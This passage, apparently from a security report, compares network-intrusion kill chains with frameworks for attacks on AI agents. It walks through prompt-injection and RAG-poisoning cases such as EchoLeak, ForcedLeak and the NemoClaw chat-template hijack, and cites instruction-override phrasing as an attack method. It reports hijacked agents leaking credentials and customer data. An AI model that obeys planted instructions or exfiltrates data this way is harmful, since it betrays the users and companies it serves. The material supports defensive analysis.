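The assistant may also have changed things outside its own memory, such as its start-up file, installed add-ons, email forwarding rules, or a customer's contact address. The company has to reverse each change, and none of the agents in Zhang's 90 restart trials removed the worm's text by itself. If the assistant ran code, the company has to treat the whole machine as compromised and should replace any passwords or keys the assistant could read. The company cannot recover records that have already left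 its systems.

Brodt and colleagues describe a more drastic remedy, which is to rebuild the running system at regular intervals and change its storage keys. This limits how long an attacker can keep control, but it also removes the continuity that makes a memory useful. The rebuild has to include the index too, because a rebuilt assistant that retrieves the same forum post can be compromised again.

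## How attacks on AI agents differ from network intrusion

AI researchers took the terms persistence, command and control, and lateral movement from network security, along with the kill chain. In 2011 Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin described an "intrusion kill chain" in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. They were dealing with well-resourced groups that spent years trying to get into the same networks. Patches and antivirus software did little to stop these groups because they wrote their own malware and exploited flaws still unknown to software makers.

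The term "kill chain" comes from US military doctrine, where it describes the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the damage. A failure at any step stops the process. Hutchins and his co-authors looked for ways defenders could cause that failure.

### The seven stages

| Stage | What the intruder does | One defence the paper lists |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses targets and gathers details such as email addresses | Analysing visits to the company's website |
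| Weaponization | Hides malware and a way to launch it in a file, such as a PDF | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Sends the file, usually by email, website or USB stick | An alert employee |
| Exploitation | Gets the hidden code to run, usually through a software flaw | Patching the flaw |
| Installation | Installs malware that provides lasting access | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Gives the malware orders from an outside server | A firewall rule that blocks the connection |
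| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves to other machines | A decoy system |

The paper sorts defences by whether they detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy. At the command-and-control stage, for example, a defender can detect the malware's connection, block it, interrupt it, slow it down or redirect it to a false address. The paper lists nothing under "destroy".

Hutchins and colleagues claim that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each of the chain's seven stages, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If the attacker needs only three, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51%. The claim is therefore strongest when the attacker cannot skip stages.

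Their main evidence is a series of three emails that Lockheed Martin detected in March 2009. The first, about an aerospace conference, went to five people with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet patched. The second came a day later from the same sender. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender, a new subject and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft. But it passed through the same internet address as the second email and carried the same backdoor. The defenders used such repeated details to stop the later emails at delivery. This is the company's own account of a single successful defence, but it shows how an intruder who improves one stage of an attack can still fail by reusing parts of another.

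### Objections from network security

The model soon drew criticism for focusing on keeping malware out. In *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, Engel (2014) pointed out that the first six stages cover only the break-in, while the last can include months of activity inside the network. Insiders, and outsiders who get in through remote access, may not need malware. Lockheed Martin stopped emails at the third stage, so Engel went too far in saying that defenders could do nothing directly about the first three. He recommended software that detects unusual behaviour inside a network, and had founded a company that made it.

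*Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (2022) repeats another complaint, that the model handles phishing badly. Hutchins and his co-authors did say that an intruder might exploit users instead of software. However, the defences they list for the exploitation stage are intrusion detection, patching and a restriction on running code from certain areas of memory, none of which would stop an employee from giving away her password.

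Paul Pols responded to such criticisms in 2017 with the Unified Kill Chain, which has 18 phases. *MITRE ATT&CK* (2023) notes that Pols's model covers threats beyond malware and beyond a company's perimeter, but still treats an attack as a sequence. MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods, has no fixed order, so it can describe attackers who skip stages or move back and forth between them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) prefers ATT&CK for this reason. It also argues that a kill chain's broad stages are hard to connect to specific defences, and that the approach may be too simple for the varied risks of advanced AI.

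*Comprehensive Cyberattack Chain* (2023) argues that the best-known models are too technological and ignore the spread of false information online. This omission is serious for a RAG system, because a planted falsehood can do harm without a break-in. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* still says that adversaries "must complete" its seven steps to reach their objective.

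### A point-by-point comparison

Attacks on AI systems differ from intrusions carried out with AI, though the two are easy to confuse. When a stranger's forum post gets the help assistant to email out customer records, the assistant is the target. A criminal who uses a model to find flaws in a company's network and write malware is attacking the network, and the company may not use any AI itself. Lockheed Martin's stages fit the criminal's intrusion with little change, because they describe what happens to the network, whoever or whatever carries out the attack. A model's skill at hacking is also poor evidence of how easily a planted document can hijack it.

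The table compares a typical network intrusion with an indirect prompt injection against an agent.

| | Network intrusion | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker exploits | Usually a software flaw, sometimes a person | The model's tendency to follow instructions in documents |
| What executes the attack | A computer running the attacker's code | The model, through the agent's tools |
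| Is the outcome predictable? | Usually, on the same software | Less so, because the model's response can vary |
| Whose permissions the attacker uses | Those of a compromised program or account | Those the agent already has |
| When reconnaissance happens | Mostly before the break-in | Before the attack, and sometimes during it |
| What traces remain | Malware, altered files and network connections | A document, retrieval logs and apparently normal tool calls |
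| What counts as a patch | A code change that removes the flaw | A blocked route or a withdrawn permission |

Repairs are harder to check on an AI agent because the model can respond differently to the same input. After patching a database, an administrator can usually replay the attack once to see whether it fails. Suppose a forum post hijacks the help assistant in 1% of runs, and the company tries a repair that does nothing. If the runs are independent, there is a 37% chance that the attack will fail in all of a hundred replays. The company would need about 300 failed replays in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had dropped below 1%, and that result would apply only to the wording it tested.

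Attackers also gain permissions differently. A network intruder may start on an ordinary employee's machine and have to steal more passwords to reach the customer records. The help assistant can already read those records. Brodt and colleagues still include "privilege escalation" in their kill chain, but they use the term to mean jailbreaking, which gives the model no new account or administrator rights.

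Brodt and colleagues also argue that reconnaissance comes later in an attack on an AI agent than in a network intrusion. Once a planted prompt is in the context window, it can direct the model to look for files, other agents and places to store instructions. This helps an attacker who does not know which application will read their web page. But they record such reconnaissance in only one of the 36 incidents and studies they reviewed. Attackers usually do much of this work beforehand, as the EchoLeak researchers did when they searched Microsoft's list of approved sites.

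The 2009 defenders looked for traces such as file names, internet addresses and a particular backdoor. Exact matches are less useful against planted text because an attacker can easily reword an instruction, so behaviour is a better guide. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises operators to log tool calls and perhaps everything the model reads and writes. He argues that an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls could reveal it early.

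The destination of stolen data can also leave a trace, such as a domain registration. In ForcedLeak, an attack on a Salesforce agent that Brodt and colleagues describe, an attacker could get customer data out by paying just $5 to register an expired web domain that was still on the approved list.

Adobe's patch on 10 March removed the flaw behind the first two 2009 emails, whereas Microsoft's repairs to Copilot left the model able to follow planted instructions. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because Hutchins and colleagues had already rejected the assumption that a compromise comes from a fixable flaw. They expected persistent intruders to keep finding new flaws, so they placed defences at every stage of an intrusion. The same reasoning supports layered defences around a model that nobody can fully repair.

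Indirect prompt injection is more like phishing than like a software exploit. A phishing email tries to persuade a reader who already has access, it sometimes fails, and no patch prevents it. Critics found the original kill chain weak on phishing, so it will probably have a similar weakness when applied to AI agents. However, employees differ in what they will believe, while many companies may use the same model, so an attacker who finds wording that works against one company can often reuse it against others.

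Attacks on agents and network intrusions can also have the same result. Chang and colleagues' planted emails led agents to leak an SSH key, which network intruders often seek too. Brodt and colleagues list a case in which text in a project-management ticket led the coding assistant Cursor to leak credentials, and another in which a web page got the coding agent Devin to install conventional remote-control malware. Network defenders could look for that malware as they would in any other intrusion.

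### What the SQL injection analogy gets right

Willison's comparison with SQL injection explains the cause of prompt injection well, but David C considers the comparison dangerous because it can lead experienced web developers to expect a fix as good as the one for SQL injection.

Suppose the software company's website looks up customers by name, and a visitor types a database command into the name field. With a parameterised query, the developer's command has a marked space for the name, and the database treats any text in that space as data, however it is worded. It then searches for a customer whose name is the text the visitor typed, and finds nobody.

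A general language model has no separate space for data. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. Developers can train a model to give less weight to the CV or mark where the CV begins and ends, but the model still processes it together with their instructions. In December 2025, he wrote that it was very possible that prompt injection might never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

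Part of the difficulty is that users often want a model to act on instructions in a document. A support worker may reasonably ask the help assistant to follow the reset procedure in the manual, so the assistant has to follow some instructions in the retrieved text and ignore others. A website never needs to run a customer's name as a command, so the developer can decide in advance, by using a parameterised query, that everything in the name field is data.

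Brodt and colleagues describe designs meant to separate instructions from data more strongly, either by using a separate model for untrusted content or by representing instructions and data differently inside one model. They classify these as prevention, but warn that the designs require extensive redesign and restrict what the system can do. Those limits may be less of a problem for a narrow application than for a general assistant that has to move freely between conversation and documents.

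The same paper compares prompt injection with three older kinds of injection, which target databases, script interpreters and operating-system shells. These are the main differences it lists between SQL and prompt injection:

| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the attack | SQL | Ordinary language, including disguised text, images and audio |
| Root cause | Code and data are not separate | Instructions and user input are not separate |
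| What executes it | Database engine | Language model |
| Outcome | Deterministic | Non-deterministic |
| Reach | Database | Whole application and its permissions |
| Possible results | Corrupted or stolen data | Theft, spying, worms and running code |

The root cause is nearly the same in both columns, which supports the original analogy. The two differ most in their remedy, which the full ten-point comparison leaves out. The table also understates the danger of SQL injection. As David C notes, an attack can let an intruder run code as the database server, so the damage may spread beyond the stored data. Brodt and colleagues themselves find script injection a closer match, since it also compromises an application and can lead to running code.

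David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and argues that they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also warns that prompt injection may follow the same course as SQL injection, which first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Years of breaches led to safer defaults. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of software before anyone has found an equally reliable fix.

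### The NemoClaw flaw

In August 2026, Oasis Security disclosed an attack that started in a web browser and reached a model's hidden instructions. It targeted NemoClaw, an NVIDIA tool that runs the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, an isolated area meant to protect the rest of the computer. The agent can use a model on the same computer through a program called Ollama.

*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) traces the flaw to the way NemoClaw set up Ollama. Ollama normally accepts connections only from its own computer, but the sandbox could not reach it that way. NemoClaw therefore made Ollama available on all of the computer's network connections, although the installation message still described it as local. Ollama had no password and relied on two checks to keep web pages out, and the new setting disabled one of them.

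An attacker could get past the other check with DNS rebinding, an established web technique. After the user opens the attacker's page, the attacker points the page's domain name to the user's own computer. The browser still treats the page and the computer as one site, so the page can send commands to Ollama. Up to this point, the attack does not involve persuading a model.

The page then alters the chat template, which Ollama uses to turn the agent's messages into the text the model reads. The altered template adds the attacker's instruction to whatever system prompt the agent sends. The instruction remains there in every later conversation, and the agent cannot see it. The researchers had first considered adding a hidden system prompt, but OpenClaw sends its own, which would override it.

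Lockheed Martin's stages fit the first part of this attack well. The web page is the delivery, the faulty setup is what the attacker exploits, and the altered template is the installation. But the attacker has installed an instruction in ordinary language, which does harm only if the model follows it. The model is more likely to follow it than a line in a forum post, because it is in the system prompt, which models learn to rank above other text.

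The NemoClaw attack is not an indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, since the agent does not retrieve a hostile document. It also only partly fits Brodt and colleagues' definition of promptware, which excludes conventional software exploits because they do not begin with a prompt or use the model to do harm. The NemoClaw attack does not begin with a prompt, but it does use the model.

In Itach and Luz's demonstration, the agent's answer contained a marker they had planted, which shows that the hidden text influenced the model. They also warn that an attacker could make the agent write insecure code or send out private conversations, but the marker is weaker evidence for that, because a model might refuse a more harmful instruction. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. NSFOCUS found no reports of real attacks at the time of disclosure.

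NSFOCUS also claims that restarting or reloading the model does not remove the altered template. The attacker's page could read and replace the template, so the computer's owner should be able to inspect it and restore the original.

The sandbox offered limited protection because the attacker did not need to escape from it. It restricted what the agent could do to the computer, but the agent might still have permission to use the company's code, cloud services and internal systems. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), Randolph Barr of the security firm Cequence places the risk in "the plumbing around" the model. That fairly describes the entry point, which developers can fix like other web flaws. Another expert told SiliconANGLE that NemoClaw's current design already blocks the exposed setup in the configurations it covers. Blocking it would not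 by itself restore a template that an attacker had already changed.

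## The staged frameworks compared

Lockheed Martin drew up its stages to describe attacks by intruders who install malware. Several groups have since written versions for attacks on AI systems. NVIDIA published its AI Kill Chain in September 2025, and Brodt and colleagues followed with the promptware kill chain in January 2026. In April, a team at Texas A&M University based a third chain on security flaws in OpenClaw. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers much of the same material but has no fixed order.

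All four frameworks can describe an attack in which a forum post causes a company's documents to leak. But they divide the attack into stages at different points and sometimes use the same name for different events, so two accounts of the same incident can seem to conflict.

### A forum post in NVIDIA's five stages

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. A loop called iterate/pivot covers agents that plan and act over many steps. NVIDIA explains the stages with an imaginary RAG application much like the help assistant, which answers from internal documents and from comments on a public developer forum.

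In the recon stage, the attacker wants to know how text he controls could reach the model, what tools and memory the application has, and where its safeguards are. He reads the public documentation, tries different inputs and provokes error messages. He learns that the index contains valuable documents he cannot open, and that forum comments go into the same index. He discovers that the model can read certain invisible characters that the system doesn't remove, and that the web page displaying the answers may leak data.

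He then writes a forum post with instructions hidden in those invisible characters, and the indexing software adds it to the index. NVIDIA calls this the poison stage. The term is broader than knowledge poisoning because it covers any way of placing hostile input where a model will process it, including typing it in as a user or tampering with training data.

The hijack begins when another user asks about the subject of the post. The search returns the post along with internal documents. The model then follows the hidden instructions and encodes those documents in a web address in its answer. NVIDIA calls persistence "automatic" in this case, because the post can affect more questions for as long as it stays in the index.

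In the impact stage, the user's browser loads the address, which sends the data to the attacker's server. NVIDIA lists data theft under both hijack and impact, but the model writing the data into its answer and the browser sending it are separate events. A defender can still stop the theft between them, as Microsoft tried to do with the safeguards that EchoLeak bypassed.

The example does not use the iterate/pivot loop because the application follows a fixed sequence of steps. In a more autonomous agent, an attacker could use the hijacked model to poison other sources, replace the agent's goals or fetch new instructions on each pass. NVIDIA therefore treats command and control (C2) and lateral movement as ways of repeating earlier stages, while Brodt and colleagues give each its own stage.

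NVIDIA wrote the example to explain the stages, so everything goes right for the attacker, and the search easily returns his post. The framework has no stage for retrieval, which falls between poison and hijack. In Chang and colleagues' tests, an off-topic instruction never reached the top five results without a trigger fragment. A company that planned its defences around the five stages alone could overlook that a poisoned document must rank among the top K results to be retrieved.

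### From five promptware stages to seven

In the January version of the promptware kill chain, the attacker gets hostile text into the context window (initial access), overcomes the model's refusals (privilege escalation), makes the attack last (persistence), spreads it to other users or applications (lateral movement) and carries out his plan (actions on objective). The February version adds reconnaissance after privilege escalation and command and control (C2) after persistence. Brodt and colleagues had treated C2 in January as the most advanced form of persistence.

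The longer chain changed their assessment of attacks they had already studied. In January, they wrote that several studies had demonstrated the complete chain, including the calendar attack on Gemini. In February, they found that none of the 36 cases they reviewed covered all seven stages. They credited the Gemini attack with five stages both times, which was the complete chain in January but two stages short in February. A statement that an attack "covers the whole chain" therefore means little unless it gives the number of stages in the chain.

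In the January version, Brodt and colleagues also expect a document planted in an index to become less effective over time, because search systems typically favour recent text and newer documents push it down the rankings. This is plausible for a mailbox, but a plain embedding search ignores dates, so a planted post would lose its place only if newer documents matched the question better.

### ATLAS and its agent entries

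ATLAS is a matrix of tactics and techniques. A tactic is a goal of the attacker, such as exfiltration, and a technique is a way of achieving it. An attack can combine techniques in any order and leave most of the matrix unused.

The catalogue has grown quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, citing MITRE's change log, lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques in version 5.1.0, from November 2025. A month earlier, the catalogue had 15 tactics and 66 techniques. These counts are now out of date. MITRE now numbers releases by date, and Damianakis and Psounis use v2026.08, from August 2026, in their comparison of prompt-injection frameworks.

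Many of the newer entries concern agents. The security firm Zenity worked with MITRE on 14 techniques and sub-techniques, including AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker influences an agent's answers or actions by manipulating the context its model uses. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists others, such as discovering an agent's knowledge, tools and activation triggers, collecting data from a RAG database, and sending data out through one of the agent's tools. The same update renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", which reflects how the products had changed since the plugin attacks of 2023. Together with RAG Poisoning and False RAG Entry Injection, these entries cover most of the steps from planting a document to achieving the attacker's goal.

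ATLAS users can still put techniques in order when they study a particular system. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS, drew them as a flow and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. This keeps the main benefit of a kill chain, showing where a defence would stop the most attacks, without assuming that every attack follows the same sequence.

### The OpenClaw chain and context manipulation

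*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Its taxonomy records which part of the software has each flaw and the stage of an attack at which the flaw helps the attacker. The six stages are initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact.

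Suwansathit and colleagues took five of these stages from MITRE's ATT&CK and added context manipulation themselves. At this stage, the attacker corrupts what the model reads so that it produces the output the attacker wants, without running any code of their own. The agent then makes tool calls that its security checks cannot distinguish from legitimate ones. Suwansathit and colleagues describe this stage as new and as the defining feature of attacks on AI agents. It is new compared with ATT&CK, but NVIDIA had described much the same thing seven months earlier as its hijack stage, and ATLAS has an entry for it.

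Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concerned the agent's context window, compared with 121 for the gateway that connects OpenClaw's components and 119 for its links to messaging services. People mostly file advisories about flaws a developer can repair, and a model's tendency to follow planted text is not that kind of flaw, so the low count doesn't mean that context manipulation is rare in attacks. The counts also show how much conventional software surrounds the model. Several messaging links, for example, identified trusted senders by display names or usernames that anyone could copy or take over.

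One of the attacks they describe fits their chain poorly. Somebody published an OpenClaw add-on that supposedly retrieved financial data. OpenClaw loaded the add-on's instructions with the same authority as the owner's, and they described a separate download as essential. The agent passed this on to the user. A user who trusted it and ran the download would install malware. The attack needed initial access and context manipulation, but no stolen credentials. It also bypassed the execution stage as the researchers define it, because the user, not the agent, ran the command.

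### One attack in four frameworks

The table maps NVIDIA's forum-post example onto all four frameworks. NVIDIA assigned the stages in its own column. The other columns apply each framework's definitions to the same events, and some of the matches are loose.

| Event | NVIDIA | Promptware (February) | ATLAS | OpenClaw chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies and tests the application | Recon | Before the first stage | Discover AI Agent Configuration (closest match) | Before the first stage |
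| The indexing software stores the post | Poison | Persistence begins | RAG Poisoning | Initial access |
| A question brings the post into the context window | Hijack | Initial access | LLM Prompt Injection | Context manipulation |
| The model writes internal documents into a web address | Hijack | Actions on objective, after privilege escalation if the model would otherwise refuse | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | Context manipulation |
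| The browser sends the data to the attacker | Impact | Actions on objective | Exfiltration, but not through a tool call | Impact |
| The post remains in the index | Persist | Persistence | RAG Poisoning | No separate stage |
| The attacker sends new orders or spreads the attack | Iterate/pivot, unused | C2 and lateral movement, unused | Unused | Unused |

In the OpenClaw chain, "initial access" happens when the post enters the system. In the promptware chain, it happens when the post enters the context window, which could be weeks later. If a company reports that it stopped an attack at initial access, it may have kept the post out of its index, or the post may still be there but have ranked too low to be retrieved, in which case the company still needs to delete it.

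The promptware chain also has no stage for when the model starts to follow the planted text. Brodt and colleagues say access is enough if the model would carry out the request anyway, and otherwise the attacker has to jailbreak it. But recent models ignore most planted commands, including requests for ordinary actions such as sending an email. Getting the model to obey is a real obstacle, and the frameworks from NVIDIA and from Suwansathit and colleagues describe it better by giving it a stage.

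### Reconnaissance, privilege escalation and persistence

NVIDIA puts reconnaissance first, as Lockheed Martin did, and means the attacker's study of the application from outside. Brodt and colleagues put it third in their promptware kill chain, where it is a search that the hijacked model carries out from inside. McHugh treats that search as one possible purpose of the injected instructions, alongside theft or taking an action, rather than as a stage.

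One attack can include both kinds of reconnaissance. A stranger might study the help assistant before writing his post, then use the post to ask the assistant which tools it has. The difference matters to defenders because vaguer error messages can hinder outside research but don't stop a hijacked model from looking through files. Published attacks mostly depend on outside research, so NVIDIA's order fits them better.

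"Privilege escalation" is more confusing because the papers use it differently. In ordinary computer security, it means gaining rights that an account or program did not have. Brodt and colleagues use it for jailbreaking, and define a model's privilege as its willingness to use abilities it was trained to withhold. Suwansathit and colleagues stay closer to the usual meaning. Their attacker uses stolen credentials or weak rules to run commands with greater authority, often by changing the settings that control what the agent may do.

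McHugh argues that the literature uses "escalation" for both alignment bypass, which overcomes a refusal, and capability abuse, which gets an agent to use permissions it already has. McHugh puts EchoLeak mainly in the second group. The distinction is helpful, but "escalation" is an odd name for capability abuse, which is the confused deputy problem and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

Three forum posts illustrate the difference:

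| What the post gets the help assistant to do | Brodt and colleagues | Suwansathit and colleagues | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a customer's record, which it is willing and able to do | No escalation | No escalation | Capability abuse |
| Reveal information that it normally refuses to reveal | Escalation | No escalation | Alignment bypass |
| Add a forbidden command to its own approved list | Escalation only if it would normally refuse | Escalation | Capability abuse, perhaps with alignment bypass |

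Promptware's privilege escalation stage is also hard to separate from the injection that precedes it. The January paper gives a command to ignore earlier instructions as an early example of direct prompt injection, and again as the first kind of jailbreak. It lists "instruction override" as the privilege escalation method for four of the seven attacks in its table. McHugh would usually classify such a command as the part of the text that breaks away from the trusted instructions. If one sentence can count as both initial access and privilege escalation, many simple attacks will appear to have an extra stage.

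Brodt and colleagues count persistence as a stage even when the index supplies it. NVIDIA does too, but notes that the attacker did nothing extra. McHugh records persistence in a separate field because whether a text survives is a separate question from how it arrived. Suwansathit and colleagues have no persistence stage. They put poisoned memories and session histories under context manipulation, and lasting backdoors under impact.

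Counting a stage that happens automatically can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a company estimates that an attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each of NVIDIA's five stages, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But if the index keeps every document, every attacker gets through the persist stage, and the chance is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The attacker also doesn't need persistence for the first theft. Persistence is useful as a separate stage when the attacker has to do something to achieve it, such as getting the assistant to save a memory, because the company can then block that action.

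### Skipped stages

If an attacker can skip most of the stages, the word "chain" overstates how much they depend on each other. Hutchins and colleagues argued that breaking any one link stops an intrusion, but blocking command and control doesn't stop an attack that never uses it. The fake finance add-on and all 36 of Brodt and colleagues' cases skip at least one stage of the relevant chain.

Brodt and colleagues anticipate this objection. In the January version, they say that attackers may skip or merge stages, or carry out several at once, and they call the framework "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". McHugh, in comparing his own model with theirs, also treats every stage as optional and the order as flexible.

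This is a fair reply if the company uses the stages as a checklist. Its staff can ask whether the help assistant has a memory, whether it can fetch new instructions, and whether another assistant will read what it writes. Each "no" rules out one way for an attack to get worse. But a checklist doesn't show that breaking one link is enough to stop an attack. The company has to block something that the particular attack needs, such as a way to send data out.

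The reply also weakens the case for measuring risk by counting stages. Brodt and colleagues argue that an application that has no powerful tools and allows no persistence or lateral movement is safer than one that allows every stage. That is reasonable for two otherwise similar applications, but it doesn't follow that an attack with more stages does more harm. The theft from the Freysa agent needed only one conversation. The January paper bases the severity of an attack on the tools the application can use, the extent of its permissions and how much it does without human approval. These are probably better guides to the possible damage than the number of stages.

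### The comparison with malware

Brodt and colleagues place promptware in the same tradition as the malware Stuxnet, NotPetya and Mirai. They say a shared vocabulary will help AI researchers and network defenders learn from each other. Promptware does overlap with traditional malware. A false memory that makes an assistant send out every conversation works as spyware, and an email that copies itself through other people's assistants can reasonably be called a worm.

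The comparison with malware can still mislead, because malware contains code that a computer runs, while a planted prompt depends on how a model responds. McHugh notes that the same injected text can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and he recommends recording an expected range of success rates instead of a yes or no. A diagram of stages usually leaves these rates out. Chang and colleagues' SSH-key attack would look much the same on a chart for one agent as for several agents working together, although GPT-4o leaked the key far more often with several agents.

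David C's NCSC warning about SQL injection also applies here, because a familiar name can lead people to expect a familiar remedy. Antivirus software is a poor model for dealing with text that an attacker can easily reword. Brodt and colleagues cite the warning and don't promise such a remedy. They describe filters as pattern-matching that a new prompt can evade, and advise defenders to assume that hostile text will get in. Their comparison with malware is therefore safer for planning for the later consequences of an attack than for describing what a prompt is.

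Their category can also be too broad. One of the January paper's examples of financial harm is AiXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent that lost about $105,000 in early 2025 after an attacker got into its control panel and queued commands there. Those commands came through a trusted channel, so the case shows the danger of letting an agent move money more than the danger of prompt injection.

### Describing the text itself

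NVIDIA traces its forum post through every stage but doesn't give the post's wording. A post that imitates a system notice would pass through the same stages as one that claims to come from a manager in a hurry, but a team that wants to train a filter or test a model needs to know the difference between them.

McHugh's component model divides an attack into parts instead of stages. Five describe the planted text, and two describe how it reaches the model and how results leave. Applied to NVIDIA's example, they look like this:

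| Component | In the forum-post example |
|---|---|
| Carrier, the harmless-looking content | The forum post |
| Delivery vector | Indirect, through the index |
| Concealment | Invisible characters |
| Context-break, which separates the attack from earlier instructions | Not specified |
| Privilege escalation | Capability abuse |
| Payload, or what the attacker wants done | Copy internal documents |
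| Return channel | A web request from the user's browser |

McHugh's carrier fills a gap in NVIDIA's stages because it must be relevant enough for the search to return it. He calls a carrier that is never retrieved "a dud". His model can also describe an attack with almost no stages. In June 2025, somebody uploaded malware containing an instruction for any AI system analysing it to report it as harmless. The attack had no persistence or return channel, and it failed against the models that the security firm Check Point tested. Analysts can still use the record to decide what kind of attempt to look for next.

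McHugh wants analysts to group attacks by purpose, so two posts meant to get customer records copied would get the same purpose label even if they shared no words. He has not tested whether his seven components help anyone catch attacks. The nearest evidence he cites comes from other researchers, who raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9% to 78.0% by prompting it with a different set of categories. He acknowledges that this does not validate his components.

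PIAtlas (Damianakis and Psounis) takes the opposite approach and classifies only how the text is built, ignoring the attacker's purpose and the route by which the text arrives. Its six classes come from a simplified account of what a model does before it acts on an instruction: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises it as an instruction, weighs any reasons for complying, places the request in a situation and chooses the form of its reply. An attacker can interfere with each of these steps without changing what he asks for.

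They labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks and 4,000 from the LLMail-Inject contest. A template can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Contest templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example by imitating a tool result | 35% | 76% |
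| Obfuscation | How easily an inspector can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as urgency | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, such as an invented role | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

The gap between the two sets is a good reason to record how an attack is built. The contest entrants relied heavily on structural spoofing, which, according to Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, the promptware chain does not cover at all. A company could therefore prepare for every stage of that chain without testing its model against a fake tool result.

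The percentages mostly describe what people tried, not which methods work best, because only about 2% of the distinct contest submissions achieved their goal. They also come from one contest about an email assistant. A language model assigned the labels, although its choice of classes agreed closely with the first author's on a sample of 300.

The six classes may not be complete either. Damianakis and Psounis compared them with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh class. But they made those judgements themselves, and 709 of the categories concerned something other than how the text is built, such as its purpose or route. They treat six as a working estimate and set out conditions for adding or merging classes.

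PIAtlas cannot replace a staged account of an attack. Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents, and none combined more than three of the six classes. Many of these attacks were clever in how they got the text to the model or the data out. The EchoLeak email, for example, gave fairly plain instructions and an excuse for following them. To stop that attack, Microsoft also needed to know that Copilot would retrieve the email and that Teams would forward the stolen data, which a classification of the email's wording doesn't show.

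## What incidents and stage-by-stage tests show

Brodt and colleagues applied their seven-stage promptware chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and recorded which stages each attack reached.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Share with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
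| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 61% |

No attack went beyond five stages. Only ZombAI and Reprompt used prompts for command and control, and only one other attack had the hijacked model do its own reconnaissance. A seven-stage attack would need both of these rare stages and the other five.

The paper gives different totals for attacks with at least four stages. The abstract says "at least twenty-one" and the introduction "at least fifteen", but the table and a case-by-case count both give 22. The introduction's figure matches the 2025–26 row alone, so it probably leaves out the seven cases from 2024. The paper also gives both five and six as the number of 2024 attacks with persistence, and its text lists two five-stage attacks from that year while its table lists three. These discrepancies don't change the overall pattern.

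How Brodt and colleagues assigned the stages matters more. They mark 17 attacks as persistent, but in nine of these the planted text only stayed in a mailbox, calendar or other store that the system searches. If those nine are not counted as persistent, the number of attacks with at least four stages falls from 22 to 17, and the number with five from nine to five. They also record privilege escalation, their term for jailbreaking, in all but three cases. EchoLeak's entry for that stage is "Auto RAG mix", which describes how Copilot combined the email with private files rather than a refusal that the attacker overcame. On a strict reading, EchoLeak had only two stages, although it was among the most serious attacks in the set.

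### What the rising count proves

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have covered steadily more of the chain. The average attack covered 2.7 stages in 2023, 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 in 2025–26. Nearly all of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on three cases. The later increase is fragile, because if two more of the 2024 attacks had reached four stages, the share reaching four stages would have been higher in 2024 than in 2025–26.

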